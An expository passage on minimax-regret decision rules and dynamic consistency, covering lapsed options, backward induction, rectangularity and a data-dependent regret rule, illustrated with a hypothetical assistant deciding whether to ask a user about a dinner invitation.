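The assistant could keep measuring regret against the morning's menu while choosing only from the options that remain. At lunchtime, the maximum regret would still be 8 for accepting and 6 for asking, so the assistant would ask as planned.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* uses this idea to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be easy or hard. The following values are invented to fit the paper's conditions:

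| Plan | Value if easy | Value if hard | Maximum regret at the start | Maximum regret on day two, lapsed plan ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 | 4 | |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the student plays and plans to study the next day. By then it is too late to study on both days. If she leaves that lapsed option out of the regret calculation, she plays again. If she includes it, studying has a maximum regret of 3 and playing has a maximum regret of 4, so she studies.

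Halpern and Leung prove that this always works if the agent learns nothing new. They also show that an agent that drops lapsed options can't always avoid reversals. In the guest list example, the assistant would plan from the start to accept on a day when leaving the list was never possible. At lunchtime, that day looks the same as the day on which the option lapsed. An assistant that considers only what is still available must do the same thing on both days, so it has to abandon one of its plans.

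This approach gives up the principle that a decision should depend only on what can still happen. Critics consider it irrational to choose differently in two identical situations because of something that is no longer possible. The assistant also needs a record of past menus and a rule for when each decision began. Keeping old options preserves whatever plan the original menu produced, and that plan might not include a question. For example, if someone had briefly offered the weekend invitation and then withdrawn it, an assistant that kept it in the calculation would go on accepting the dinner without asking.

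Restoring the old menu is also not enough when the agent receives information, such as a user's answer. When the user's answers about dinner were sometimes wrong, an assistant that updated each possible prior separately did well to commit in advance to following her answer, but once she had said yes, it had no reason to prefer accepting. No option has lapsed in that case, so there is no option to restore.

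Consistency in such cases requires the set of priors to satisfy a condition called rectangularity. Roughly, the set must include every combination of its beliefs about which answer she will give with its beliefs about what each answer would mean. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* notes that this condition often fails in practice. In the dinner example, enlarging the set to satisfy it would add the possibility that her answers are always wrong. The assistant would then be consistent, but only because it had discarded what it knew about her reliability, and it would see no benefit in following her answers even when planning in advance.

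### Predicting the later choice

Another approach is backward induction, in which an agent works out what it will want to do at each later stage and considers only plans it would carry out. Economists call such an agent sophisticated. In the restaurant example, a sophisticated diner knows she would order stir-fry once she sat down, so she rules out the plan to order rice. She compares stir-fry with the Italian food and goes to the Italian restaurant.

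She avoids surprising herself, but she loses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The rice is still on the Chinese menu, and if she could commit to ordering it, she would do better as judged by her original standard.

An assistant using backward induction would foresee in the morning that it would accept the invitation at lunchtime. Its choice is therefore between accepting later, with a maximum regret of 8, and leaving the guest list now, with a maximum regret of 30, so it waits and then accepts. Anyone who checked its plan would at least know that it wasn't going to ask, but the user still isn't asked, and the plan's maximum regret rises from 6 to 8. The assistant could keep the better plan only by binding itself, for example by scheduling the question in the morning to go out at lunchtime.

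An agent using backward induction must also choose which menu to use when comparing the remaining plans. It could measure regret against every plan that was originally possible, or only against those it would carry out. Halpern and Leung think both choices are defensible. They give the same result in the restaurant and guest-list examples but can differ in others. Hayashi's work on sophisticated regret minimisers uses only the plans the agent would carry out.

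### A consistent regret rule for new information

In July 2026, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proposed and axiomatised a version of minimax regret for decisions that depend on data. It mainly addresses cases where a rule looks good before the data arrive but can recommend something implausible afterwards.

One example applies an established minimax-regret rule for trials that assign patients to one of two treatments by tossing a fair coin. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the first treatment and 99 of 100 recover on the second. The rule multiplies each treatment's number of patients by the amount its success rate exceeds one half. The result is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 for the first treatment and 100 × 0.49 = 49 for the second, so the rule selects the first. Almost any doctor who saw these results would prefer the second. The rule's guarantee is an average over all the data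 the trial might have produced, and a fair coin would almost never split patients this unevenly, so this case has almost no effect on the guarantee.

The proposed alternative considers the worst case separately after each possible result, then averages across results. Let z be a result, μ(z) its probability and Q(z) the set of beliefs the agent will use after seeing it. The agent picks the plan δ that minimises

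sum over z of μ(z) · [max over π in Q(z) of the expected regret of δ(z) under π]

Here δ(z) is the action the plan specifies after z, and π is a probability distribution over the unknown facts or preferences. Each result z has its own term, so the best action after z is the same whether the agent chooses it before or after seeing z.

In the dinner example, the user can answer yes or no. Suppose the assistant thinks the probability that she wants to go could be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent after a yes, and anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent after a no. The worst expected regret is then 3 for accepting after a yes and 1 for stopping after a no. If she says yes 60 per cent of the time, the value of following her answer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. After hearing either answer, the assistant still wants to follow it.

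The axioms behind the rule keep Stoye's conditions, including the weaker independence condition, and add two more. The first addition requires that how the agent compares its options after one result not depend on what it would have done after a different result. The second restores full independence of irrelevant alternatives for options whose value depends only on the result, such as a bet on whether the user will say yes. The agent must therefore treat such bets as an expected-utility maximiser would, which is how the probabilities μ arise.

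Unlike minimax regret, the rule therefore needs some probabilities. It needs fewer than a full prior, and they may be easier to find. A company can count how often its users approve a request without knowing how much they would have enjoyed each dinner. But 2.2 is an average based on that count, so it isn't a guarantee as a maximum regret is. The designer also has to choose Q(z). If Q(z) included every probability from 0 to 100 per cent after each answer, the user's answer would again be useless.

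The paper also compares the rules using an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told men how many other men supported women working outside the home. The experiment measured whether the men who took part signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In 18 overlapping subgroups, the ordinary minimax-regret rule withheld the information although a conventional statistical test favoured providing it. In one subgroup, 23.3 per cent of the men who received the information signed their wives up, compared with 6.2 per cent of those who didn't. A version of the consistent rule that used confidence intervals for Q(z) provided the information in all 18.

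The rule addresses new data, not lost options. It measures regret against the actions that are feasible after each result. If the assistant applied it to the guest list, it would judge the lunchtime decision against the options available at lunchtime and plan from the morning to accept. Its plan would be consistent, but it still wouldn't ask. If it kept using the morning's options instead, it would ask, but an option that no longer exists would be influencing its decision.
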